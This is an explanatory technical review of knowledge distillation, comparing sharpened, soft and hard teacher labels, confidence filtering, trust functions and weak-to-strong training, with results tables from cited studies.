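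*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* compares the generalised and sequence-level methods in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with the student writing half of the data for the generalised method. The generalised method beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five instruction-following tests, while the sequence-level method never beat it significantly. Averaged over the mathematics and common-sense tests, the methods did not differ significantly. The generalised method differs from the sequence-level method in using both live labels on the student's own text and soft probabilities, so the comparison cannot show which of them produces the advantage.

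## Sharpening the teacher's labels

Generalised and sequence-level distillation differ partly in how much of the teacher's uncertainty the label keeps. Sharpening makes that amount adjustable. For a label p, the sharpened probability of answer k is

p(k)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T), summed over all possible answers j.

Take a label of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent 1/T is 2, so the powers are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. They add up to 0.46, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The same label at other temperatures looks like this:

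| Temperature | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Sharpening never changes the top answer, because it raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. Answer 1 starts out twice as probable as answer 2. At T = 0.5 it is four times as probable, and at T = 0.25 sixteen times. A ratio above 1 stays above 1 at every temperature, so sharpening cannot correct a wrong label.

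Sharpening changes some labels much more than others. With two possible answers, T = 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.55 only to 0.60, but raises 0.75 to 0.90. The rise is largest at around 0.75 and is small for labels that are nearly even or already nearly hard.

If a label combines several predictions, the order of averaging and sharpening can change which class it favors. Suppose a teacher gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three versions of a photograph, and gives the remaining probability to "cat". Averaging first gives 0.57 for dog, which sharpening then increases. Turning each prediction into a hard label first gives one vote for dog and two for cat.

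### Label smoothing, high temperatures and entropy minimisation

Label smoothing works in the opposite direction from sharpening. It starts from a hard label and spreads a fixed share of the probability, say 0.1, evenly over all the answers. With three answers, a hard label of "dog" becomes 0.93 for dog and 0.03 for each of the other two. A clear photograph of a dog and a doubtful one get the same label, so the label doesn't show which wrong answers are plausible.

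A network computes a raw score (logit) for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as the formula above. Classic distillation divides both models' logits by a T above 1, so a student that fits the labels perfectly still matches the teacher. Sharpening at T = 0.5 rescales only the label, so a student that fits it perfectly ends up with logits twice as large as the teacher's. Several of the studies below vary a temperature shared by both models, and their low-temperature results are relevant to sharpening only because the labels become nearly hard.

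Entropy minimisation trains a model to be more confident in whichever class it already favours. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), a semi-supervised method for images, presents sharpening as an implicit form of entropy minimisation. That is accurate when a model labels its own data, because the label and the output come from the same network. With a frozen teacher, the two techniques can push the student towards different classes. If the teacher's label is 0.6 for dog and the student's current output is 0.7 for cat, sharpening pulls the student harder towards dog, while entropy minimisation pushes it further towards cat.

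### The case for sharper labels

The theoretical case for sharpening comes from Kumar and colleagues, who studied data that drift over time. A model trains on true labels from the earliest data, then labels a slightly later batch. A new model trains on those labels, labels the next batch, and so on. The teacher is frozen within each round.

Their proof that soft labels give a model no reason to change doesn't explain why hard labels should do any better. Hard labels help when they are combined with regularisation. Suppose the data have drifted so that some examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, though still on the correct side. The teacher's soft labels for them are close to 0.5, and a student can match these without moving the boundary. The hard labels for the same examples are 0 or 1. An unregularised student can get close to these by scaling up its weights, which also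 leaves the boundary where it is. A student with a limit on its weights can't do that, so it has to move the boundary away from the examples, which leaves it better placed for the next round of drift.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks: synthetic clusters of points, handwritten digits rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees, and American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 1973, which the model sorted by gender. The accuracy on the final batch, in per cent, was:

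| Training | Clusters | Digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never retrained | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Soft labels, with regularisation | 90.5 | 44.1 | 80.1 |
| Hard labels, without regularisation | 84.6 | 45.8 | 76.5 |
| Hard labels, with regularisation | 99.3 | 83.8 | 82.6 |

The digits give the strongest support. Hard labels or regularisation alone gained about 13 points, and the two together gained 52. On the portraits, the only one of the three datasets with natural drift, hard labels beat soft ones by 2.5 points, but the 90% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In a separate test with 20,000 digits per batch instead of 2,000, the regularised model was still about 32 points ahead of the unregularised one, so more data did not replace regularisation.

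Training on hard labels also requires a teacher that is mostly right. When the original model labelled the fully rotated digits directly, without the intermediate steps, retraining on its hard labels reached 33.0% accuracy, about one point above no retraining. The original model was wrong on about two thirds of the images, and its hard labels gave each wrong class a probability of 1.

Later theory is less clear about whether sharpening is essential. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much tighter bound on the error, which grows additively with each round of drift, whereas the earlier bound grew multiplicatively. The new bound holds for almost any loss, and they treat hard labelling as a small modification of the loss. But one of their lemmas implies that a model that is never retrained satisfies a bound of the same form, because its error can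 rise only as fast as the data drift. The bound therefore can't settle whether sharper labels help.

The argument that soft labels give the student no reason to change also assumes that the student starts as a copy of the teacher, or can at least represent it exactly. A small student that starts from random weights will change a great deal with either soft or sharpened labels. Which labels suit it better depends on what it learns from a limited number of examples, which the proof doesn't cover.

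Sharpening greatly reduced MixMatch's error, even without any drift in the data. The method runs the current model on two mildly altered versions of each unlabelled image, averages the two predictions, sharpens the average at T = 0.5 and trains on the result. On CIFAR-10, its error with 250 labelled images was 11.80% with sharpening and 27.83% without. With 4,000 labelled images, it was 6.00% and 10.59%. MixMatch has no confidence threshold, and Sohn and colleagues found that sharpening made no significant difference with one.

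MixMatch's 16-point gain from sharpening probably transfers poorly to a frozen teacher. MixMatch's model learns from its own labels, so training on sharpened labels makes its later labels more confident, and much of the gain may come from this feedback. MixMatch also averages two predictions, which flattens the label when they disagree. Sharpening reverses this flattening, but a developer who uses a single prediction doesn't have this problem.

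The evidence from noisy labels is closer to the frozen case. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) analysed a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*. A fixed share of the teacher's training labels is randomly flipped, and a student of the same design trains on the teacher's outputs. The calculation is exact in the limit of many points and dimensions. It uses a technique from statistical physics that is not yet rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

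Most of the student's improvement came from removing the noise, and hard labels did this nearly as well as soft ones. Soft labels had a clear relative advantage when there was little noise or little data, but the total improvement in those conditions was small. In a related version of the model with no noise, distillation reduced the error by less than 0.4 points.

Hard labels work well on noisy data, perhaps because they remove the uncertainty that label noise adds to the teacher's outputs. Suppose 40% of the training labels are flipped at random. Among photographs that clearly show a dog, only 60% carry the label "dog", so a teacher that has learned the noisy data perfectly outputs 0.6. That value reflects the noise in the labels, not doubt about the photograph. Sharpening with T = 0.25 raises it to 0.84, and T = 0.1 raises it to 0.98, closer to the true probability of 1.

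Takanami and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network. Distillation gained about five points with a moderate amount of data, and hard labels kept a significant part of the benefit. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) studies a similar student that gets only hard labels from a teacher with a fixed error rate in each class. It builds on earlier results showing that such a student is more accurate than its teacher for some error rates and strengths of regularisation.

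### What hard labels discard

With a hundred classes, a hard label only names one class, while a soft label contains 99 independent numbers, including how much the image resembles each of the other classes. These numbers matter most when the student has few images to learn from.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, measured the effect by varying the size of the student's training set. They trained a teacher on a full dataset and then trained pairs of identical students on a fraction of it, one with true labels and one with the teacher's soft labels. A further student trained on true labels with label smoothing. The results on CIFAR-100, in percentage points, were:

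| Share of the data | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44 | 0.48 | 9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36 | 0.38 | 25.46 |
| 20% | 53.21 | 0.48 | 16.72 |
| 40% | 65.66 | 0.60 | 8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42 | 0.47 | 2.12 |

Label smoothing gave about half a point at every size, so flattening the labels alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain came from the teacher having seen the full dataset, which the student had not. When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the teacher's soft probabilities with its hard labels, the gain shrank in every case, most of all with little data. Very low temperatures also reduced the gain, and higher ones increased it.

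The advantage disappears when true labels are plentiful. With a teacher pretrained on other images, distillation beat true labels by 5.5 points on 1,020 flower photographs (41.37% against 35.84%). On 75,750 food photographs it lost by 6.8 points (75.09% against 81.84%), probably because the teacher was right on only 70.76% of them. Soft labels also save data but not necessarily computation. When the computation used to run the teacher was included, distilling a small language model was less efficient than ordinary training in two of three cases.

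Two differences between the experiments could explain why these findings seem to conflict with those of Takanami and colleagues. With two classes, a soft label contains only one number, so it can't show which of many wrong answers is the most plausible. Also, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained their teachers on clean labels, so the teachers' uncertainty was mostly about the images. Both groups found that soft labels become relatively more valuable as data become scarcer.

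The quality of a soft label depends on how accurate the teacher's probabilities are. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses an ideal teacher that outputs the true probability of each class. If 70% of the photographs that look exactly like a given photograph show a dog, the ideal label gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. With human labels, some of those photographs are labelled "dog" and others "fox", so the student's weights keep fluctuating even after reaching their best values. With the ideal label, the loss on every example reaches its minimum at the same weights, so the fluctuation disappears.

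A real teacher's probabilities contain errors. In the analysis, the fluctuation for a class with true probability P is proportional to 1/P with human labels, and to ν/P² with a teacher whose errors have variance ν. The teacher's label therefore fluctuates less when ν is smaller than P. This limit is stricter for less likely classes. The typical error must be below 0.1 for a class with a true probability of 0.01, and below 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.0001.

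The theory assumes that the teacher's errors average out to zero. It compares the teacher's soft labels with human labels, not with the same teacher's hard labels, which also don't vary between identical photographs. It still shows one drawback of sharpening. If the teacher's probability of 0.7 is right, sharpening it to 0.84 makes the label wrong, and a student that fits that label will be overconfident.

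To get better probabilities, Morad and colleagues used Bayesian teachers, which average the outputs of many networks with slightly different weights. In twelve pairings of networks on CIFAR-100, students of Bayesian teachers were always more accurate than students of ordinary teachers. In the best case, the student's accuracy rose from 69.36% to 73.63%, although the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one. The Laplace approximation is more useful for a developer with a frozen teacher, because it turns a finished network into a Bayesian one without retraining it from scratch. It made every teacher slightly less accurate but improved the student in eleven of the twelve pairings, by up to 3.2 points. These results suggest that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its soft labels.

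A single temperature also suits some labels better than others. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (Luong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual fixed temperature left some labels nearly hard and made others nearly uniform. Entropy is 0 for a hard label and about 4.6 for a uniform one over a hundred classes. On CIFAR-100, some labels had an entropy below 2.0 and others reached 4.5.

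One method sets the temperature separately for each image by dividing the teacher's highest logit by a constant. If the constant is 3, a highest logit of 15 gives a temperature of 5, and a highest logit of 6 gives a temperature of 2. This flattens confident predictions more than doubtful ones. The student gets its own temperature, computed the same way, and the loss gives more weight to images on which both models are confident. In one teacher-student pairing, accuracy rose from 73.33% with ordinary distillation to 74.41% with the weighting alone, 76.49% with the per-image temperatures alone and 76.96% with both. The method improved on ordinary distillation by 1.1 to 3.6 points across ten pairings on CIFAR-100, and it had the best average score in both comparisons among language models.

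In a preliminary test, Luong and colleagues changed the labels for only the 5% of images with the most confident labels. Raising the temperature for those images from 4 to 5 improved the student in all four teacher-student pairings. Replacing their soft labels with the true hard labels also improved the student in all four, and worked better than the higher temperature in three. Each change helped by less than a point. These results are an argument against using the same temperature for every image, but not quite an argument for flatter labels, because hard labels helped too.

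Soft labels can also pass on more than a developer intends. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers to memorise examples with random labels, which left no pattern to learn. They gave the student soft labels for some of these examples and tested it on the rest. In the largest experiment, the language model GPT-2 was the teacher and memorised 6,000 sequences of three numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on 80% of the sequences classified 65.2% of the others correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

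A simpler case shows how this is possible. A linear teacher with 1,600 inputs and two classes has 1,600 weights. Each exact logit gives the student one equation in those weights, so about 1,600 examples determine all of them, and the student then reproduces every answer the teacher memorised. A hard label shows only which side of the boundary an example is on. In larger networks, much of the information is in the smallest probabilities, since setting them to zero lowered the student's accuracy on the held-out examples. Sharpening at T = 0.25 nearly eliminates these probabilities, reducing the 0.1 in the label at the start of this section to less than 0.001.

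Soft labels also pass on the teacher's limitations. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12, and stopped after it had memorised its examples but before it had learned the rule. Students trained at a temperature of 10 matched this teacher closely and never learned the rule, even with five times the training. At 0.1, the student no longer depended on the teacher and could learn the rule if it had enough examples. This depended on the teacher's top answers all being correct on those examples, which made the nearly hard labels as good as true ones.

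### Preference labels from a frozen judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains to earn a high reward. A frozen language model, called the judge, can make the choices instead of people. The reward model is then the judge's student, and the same question arises of whether to train it on the judge's probabilities or only on its choices.

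Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed the judge a text with two candidate responses and used the probabilities it gave to answering "1" and "2" as labels. The judge's choice depended partly on the order of the responses, especially for smaller judges, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65, whereas two hard choices would give a tie.

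People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human preferences, a difference that was not significant. In a test of harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human preferences. Lee and colleagues chose probabilities because they are easy to extract and contain more information than a choice alone. Their main experiments compare AI labels with human ones, so they don't show how much of the success depends on soft labels.

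A common model of preferences computes the probability that A beats B from the difference between their rewards. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and sharpening at T = 0.5 doubles that to 0.81. A hard label sets no upper limit on the difference, so the reward model keeps widening the gap between two responses the judge found almost equal until something else stops it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats the soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, and notes that noise may flip a binary label. For example, a rater drawn from a population that prefers A 70% of the time will choose B 30% of the time.

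Newer methods can use this uncertainty directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses without a reward model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a regularising adjustment to DPO that depends on the soft label. With binary labels the adjustment disappears, leaving ordinary DPO, which treats every choice as correct. Sharpening the judge's probabilities to hard labels would therefore remove the protection that the adjustment provides.

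Hard labels can still work well. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which a weak language model learned to predict preferences from a small labelled set, then marked only the preferred response in each new pair. A stronger model trained on these pairs with DPO sometimes matched or surpassed one trained on human labels.

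A judge's probabilities also don't always measure its uncertainty well. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* lists three ways to get them, which can give different results: asking repeatedly and averaging the choices, asking for a numerical score, and reading the probabilities of the answer tokens. Lee and colleagues found that judges' choices matched people's more often when the judges wrote out their reasoning first. But once a judge has written reasoning that favors response A, it will probably give A a high probability, even if a second attempt would have favored B. Averaging over several attempts would reveal that uncertainty but would take several times as much compute. The usual test of a judge doesn't detect the problem because it converts each label to a hard choice before comparing it with the human one, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

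### Choosing between soft and hard labels

The evidence favours soft labels by a wide margin when there are many classes, the teacher was trained on clean data and the student has few examples. The advantage shrinks with more examples, and may be too small to notice when there are only two classes. Storage can also matter, since a soft label for a language model has one probability for every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text.

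Whether 1 is the right starting temperature depends on the teacher's calibration. If labels with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, sharpening makes them overconfident. If they are right 84% of the time, sharpening at T = 0.5 brings their confidence close to their accuracy, at least with two classes. A developer can check this by measuring accuracy on 200 examples with true labels and a teacher confidence near 0.7. The standard error is about three percentage points, small enough to tell 70% from 84%. Some overconfidence may do no harm if the student only has to choose an answer, but it matters if a later step relies on the student's probabilities, for instance to decide which cases a person should review.

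The kind of noise is the hardest factor to judge, because different kinds can produce the same label. A teacher may output 0.6 for dog because 40% of its training labels were flipped at random, because the photograph is blurred and could show a fox, or because it has learned a false rule about dogs. In the first case, sharpening removes noise that has nothing to do with the photograph. In the second, it makes the label more certain than the photograph justifies. In the third, it strengthens a mistake that will recur on every similar photograph. Checking a sample of uncertain predictions against true labels can identify the first case, because the teacher's top answer will be right much more than 60% of the time, but an accuracy of 60% fits either of the other two.

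## Dropping labels the teacher is unsure of

Sharpening raises the probability of the teacher's top answer even when that answer is wrong. Semi-supervised methods therefore usually combine it with a confidence threshold. *FlexMatch* (2021) notes that the consistency training of Xie, Dai and colleagues uses a threshold with sharpened soft labels, rather than with hard labels as FixMatch does.

If the teacher is well calibrated, a quarter of its labels with a confidence of 0.75 are wrong, and sharpening would push the student harder towards these wrong labels as well as the correct ones. Keeping only labels with a confidence of 0.95 or more would mean that at most one in twenty is wrong, so sharpening would reinforce few mistakes.

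In FixMatch, more images pass the threshold as the model that labels them improves. *Transferable Candidate Proposal with Bounded Uncertainty* (2023) notes that training can be slow early on, when fewer images pass. *Dash* (2021) argues that any fixed threshold may discard too many correct labels or keep too many wrong ones. Later methods adjust the threshold as training proceeds. FreeMatch, for example, updates an overall threshold and a separate adjustment for each class, both based on the model's current confidence.

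### The same inputs stay out

A frozen teacher's confidence in a given input never changes, so with stored labels the developer can run the filter once before training, and any label that fails stays out. Lowering the threshold halfway through training admits labels the teacher was unsure of all along. This differs from FixMatch, where labels enter late because the model has become surer of them.

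The excluded inputs are rarely a random sample. Suppose a teacher learned mostly from photographs of dogs and now labels 500 dogs and 500 cats. A confidence threshold of 0.95 might keep 400 of the dogs but only 40 of the cats, so 91% of the student's training photographs would be dogs. Because the teacher is frozen, more epochs only repeat the same 40 cats, whereas a teacher updated during training might come to recognise more.

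The developer can instead keep the 200 most confident labels in each class. This restores the balance, but the cut-off for cats has to drop until 200 pass, so more of the "cat" labels will be wrong. The cats that pass will also be the easy ones, in good light and facing the camera, so the student will have to learn to recognise a cat asleep under a blanket without seeing a photograph of one.

### Keeping only a weak teacher's surest labels

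Burns and colleagues tried this kind of filter in weak-to-strong training. They trained the strong student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak teacher was most confident. The weak labels were typically well calibrated, so confidence was a fair guide to which labels were right. Even so, on both language tasks and chess puzzles, the filter helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once they were about 70% to 80% accurate. The experiment was preliminary and not carefully tuned, so the exact range is uncertain.

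For the language tasks, part of the explanation may be that the labels were soft. The gradient on the student's score is proportional to the difference between the label and the student's current output. If the output is 0.5, a label of 0.95 produces a gradient nine times as large as a label of 0.55, so calibrated soft labels already give less weight to answers the teacher is unsure of. However, the chess labels were single moves with no probabilities attached, and the filter was no more useful there.

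The other likely reason is that the filter removes hard examples. Burns and colleagues tested the effect of losing hard examples in a separate experiment, using true labels so that label errors couldn't affect the results. They fine-tuned models on chess puzzles below a difficulty rating, with cut-offs from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. Fine-tuning improved the models' average performance, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about the same as without it or slightly worse.

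On the language tasks, they counted an example as hard if only large models got it right consistently. When they raised the maximum difficulty while keeping the number of training examples constant, test accuracy generally rose. For small models, it fell again once the examples became too hard for them to fit. Large models trained on easy examples often did well, so leaving out hard examples does not always reduce accuracy much.

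### Giving the hard questions a second chance

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to filter the labels without losing the hard questions. Their method has two stages:

1. The weak teacher answers each mathematics question ten times. Its confidence is the share of the ten attempts that agree on the most common answer. The strong student trains only on questions above a threshold.
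2. The fine-tuned student answers the discarded questions, also several times. The answers it gives consistently enough join the training set, and the original strong model trains again from the start on the combined set.

In the second stage, the student becomes a new frozen teacher that is better than the first. This single update provides some of the benefit of updating the teacher continuously.

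The first-stage results show how much the threshold matters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The Llama 3 student has 70 billion parameters and its teacher has 8 billion. The DeepSeek student has 67 billion and its teacher has 7 billion.

| Attempts that must agree | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 16.8 |
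| 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 22.6 | – |
| Teacher alone | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| True labels | 33.2 | 19.6 |

The best agreement threshold was 70% for one pair of models and 30% for the other. With the Llama models, requiring complete agreement left the most accurate labels but produced a student worse than its teacher. Stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's scale of 1 to 5, and cut the share on counting and probability from 10.79% to 4.31%.

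The second stage raised the best result to 35.2% for Llama and 21.8% for DeepSeek. This stage needs its own filter. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, one Llama student's accuracy rose from 80.07% to 81.50% when the recovered answers had to pass a threshold, but fell to 78.84% when all of them were included.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they are the best of many threshold combinations tried on the same test problems. With 500 problems, the standard error is about two points. With a first threshold of 60%, the Llama student scored 31.4% on MATH after the first stage and between 27.0% and 32.4% after the second, depending on the second threshold. A test of the DeepSeek student on 5,000 problems is more reassuring. Its best result was 20.0% after the first stage and 21.3% after the second, compared with 20.1% for true labels.

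### Why rescaling the confidence doesn't help

Two-stage filtering recovers questions that the threshold discarded, but it doesn't remove wrong labels that pass. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 photographs and gets 800 right, and its confidence passes the threshold on 300 of the right labels and 100 of the wrong ones. Filtering by confidence then raises the share of wrong labels from 20% to 25%.

An obvious remedy is to correct the teacher's confidence by choosing a better temperature, which is a standard way to calibrate a classifier. With two possible answers, this only moves the threshold, as Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation*. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds by their square root, so a flattened label reaches 4 to 1 only if its original odds were at least 16 to 1, a confidence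 of 0.94. In general, a threshold τ on rescaled labels admits the labels whose original odds exceed

(τ / (1 − τ))^T.

Sharpening does not change how the labels rank by confidence. If a wrong label had a higher confidence than a right one, no threshold can keep the right one while dropping the wrong one. Sharpening before filtering also lets more labels past a given threshold. At T = 0.5, a threshold of 0.95 on the sharpened labels keeps every label with an original confidence above 0.81.

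With more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can change how labels rank by confidence. Suppose one label has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45 on the top answer and 0.01 on each of 55 others. The first has the higher confidence, but after sharpening at T = 0.5 its top answer has a probability of 0.51, while the second label's has 0.97. The new ranking still depends only on the teacher's probabilities, so a wrong answer with a probability close to 1 stays near the top.

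Ma and colleagues trained a student to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using a frozen teacher that read CT scans of the same patients. The student always trained on the true labels, and also on the teacher's labels when the teacher's confidence exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, the filter kept a wrong "non-COVID" label with confidence 0.9997 and dropped a correct "COVID-19" label with confidence 0.76.

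The filter also looked better than it was, because the teacher labelled the same patients it had trained on. Of the labels above 0.80, 96.5% were right for those patients, but only 77.2% were right for patients new to the teacher. A developer can avoid this by training the teacher on one half of the labelled data and having it label the other half, as Burns and colleagues did.

### Trust functions

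A better filter needs information that the teacher's output probabilities don't contain. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look for it in the teacher's internal representations, the lists of numbers each layer computes to represent the text so far. They feed the last layer's representation at the final token of an answer to a small network that predicts whether the answer is right. They train this network, the trust function, on questions with known answers. It then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones.

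The table shows six of their 21 pairings of teacher and student, with test accuracy in per cent. The trained students in each row all used the same number of examples.

| Task and models | Untrained student | Random teacher labels | Most confident labels | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
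| MATH, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| AIME competition problems, Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The trust function beat selection by the teacher's confidence in 20 of the 21 pairings. On multiple-choice questions, selecting by confidence came within 0.4 points of random selection in all eight pairings. This agrees with Burns and colleagues, although the teachers here were right only 43% to 53% of the time, which should have given a filter more room to help. On MATH, training on the most confident labels left the student worse than no training.

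The chess scores partly measure whether a model can write a valid move. The untrained models scored zero because they often failed to do so, and even wrong labels can teach the format. That probably explains how a student reached 38.1% on randomly chosen labels from a teacher that solved 6.9% of the puzzles.

Surprisingly, the student in the last row also scored higher with the filtered labels than with the true ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the teacher's moves on the selected puzzles with the dataset's own answers, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. So most of the advantage over the 39.9% came from which puzzles the student trained on. The selected puzzles were easier than average, so the researchers tested whether that was the reason by training students on unfiltered labels for equally easy puzzles. A student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 24.8%, close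 to the 25.4% with the trust function. One with 14 billion scored 35.9%, below even random selection, so easier puzzles don't explain the gain for large students.

Trust functions need many true labels. A common measure of a filter is the chance that it scores a random right label above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On chess puzzles, a trust function reached 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labels can come from a different dataset if the format is the same. A trust function trained on one large multiple-choice test averaged 0.92 on five others, but one trained on chess scored 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

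A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. For the multiple-choice tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000, a number that nobody would know in practice. They also describe a method that needs only a small sample of true labels from the new task. For each candidate threshold, take the n sampled labels that pass, measure the share r that are wrong, and compute

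r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The true share of wrong labels is below this bound with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the threshold was chosen in advance. If 4% of 500 passing labels are wrong and δ is 0.05, the bound is 9.5%. With 100 passing labels at the same error rate, it is 16%. In the paper's test, the loosest threshold with a bound of at most 10% kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong. Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee somewhat. The same calculation works for a filter based on ordinary confidence, and would reveal a teacher that is often confidently wrong.

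### Using the student's own answer

A developer can also replace a doubtful label instead of discarding it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) replace the weak teacher's label when the strong student can probably answer the question itself. They train the student to predict whether it can answer a question, using a separate set of science questions with true answers. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a weighted average of the teacher's label (weight 0.9) and the mean label of similar questions (weight 0.1), so a label of 0.4 whose neighbours average 0.9 becomes 0.45.

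With a teacher of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the accuracy in per cent on three question-answering tasks was:

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Weak labels, plus learning to predict what it knows | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| The same, with its own answers where it probably knows | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
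| Full method, with blended labels | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |
| True labels | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

The full method gained about 2.5 points on every task, but choosing between the student's answers and the teacher's labels added only 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85 points of this. On SciQ and BoolQ, most of the gain came before this step, when the student had only learned to predict what it knows and still trained on every weak label. The extra training on questions with true answers may have helped by itself.

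The method also depends on how well the student's self-assessment carries over to new tasks. After training on the science questions, the student rated a random question it could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time on SciQ, another set of science questions. On GSM8K's word problems it did so 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and training on GSM8K itself raised this only to 69%. A student that overrates itself on such problems would replace the teacher's labels with its own wrong answers and train on them, which brings back the risk of confirmation bias that a frozen teacher otherwise avoids.

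## When consistency can correct the teacher's mistakes

Consistency training can correct some of the teacher's wrong labels without first identifying them, as a filter must. Suppose a teacher labels 50 photographs of similar brown dogs and calls three of them cats. A student that must give similar photographs the same answer cannot fit all 50 labels. Calling them all dogs contradicts three labels and calling them all cats contradicts 47, so the student fits the labels best by calling them all dogs, which is correct.

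Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a theorem about a fixed teacher. The theorem holds for any kind of classifier, whereas Kumar and colleagues' results on drifting data mainly concerned linear models. The teacher gives each unaltered input a hard label. The student fits these labels and is also trained to give the same answer on every altered version of an input. This resembles Noisy Student, where the teacher labels clean inputs and the student trains on distorted ones. The theorem covers stored labels but not live ones, and it doesn't apply to sharpening because its labels are already hard.

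### Neighbours, expansion and overlap

The theorem starts from everything that augmentation can do to an input x. Wei and colleagues write B(x) for the set of all its altered versions, together with any point within a small distance r of one of them. Two inputs are neighbours if they have an altered version in common:

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) and B(x′) overlap}.

Two photographs of brown dogs on grass may be neighbours because some crop and colour change of one gives the same picture as some crop and colour change of the other. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains V and all the neighbours of its members.

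Expansion describes how quickly neighbourhoods grow within a class. Take any small set of dogs. If the dogs in its neighbourhood are always at least c times as common as the set, the class has an expansion factor of c. In symbols, with Pᵢ for probability within class i, every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a must satisfy

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}.

A factor of 1 guarantees nothing, since a set is always part of its own neighbourhood.

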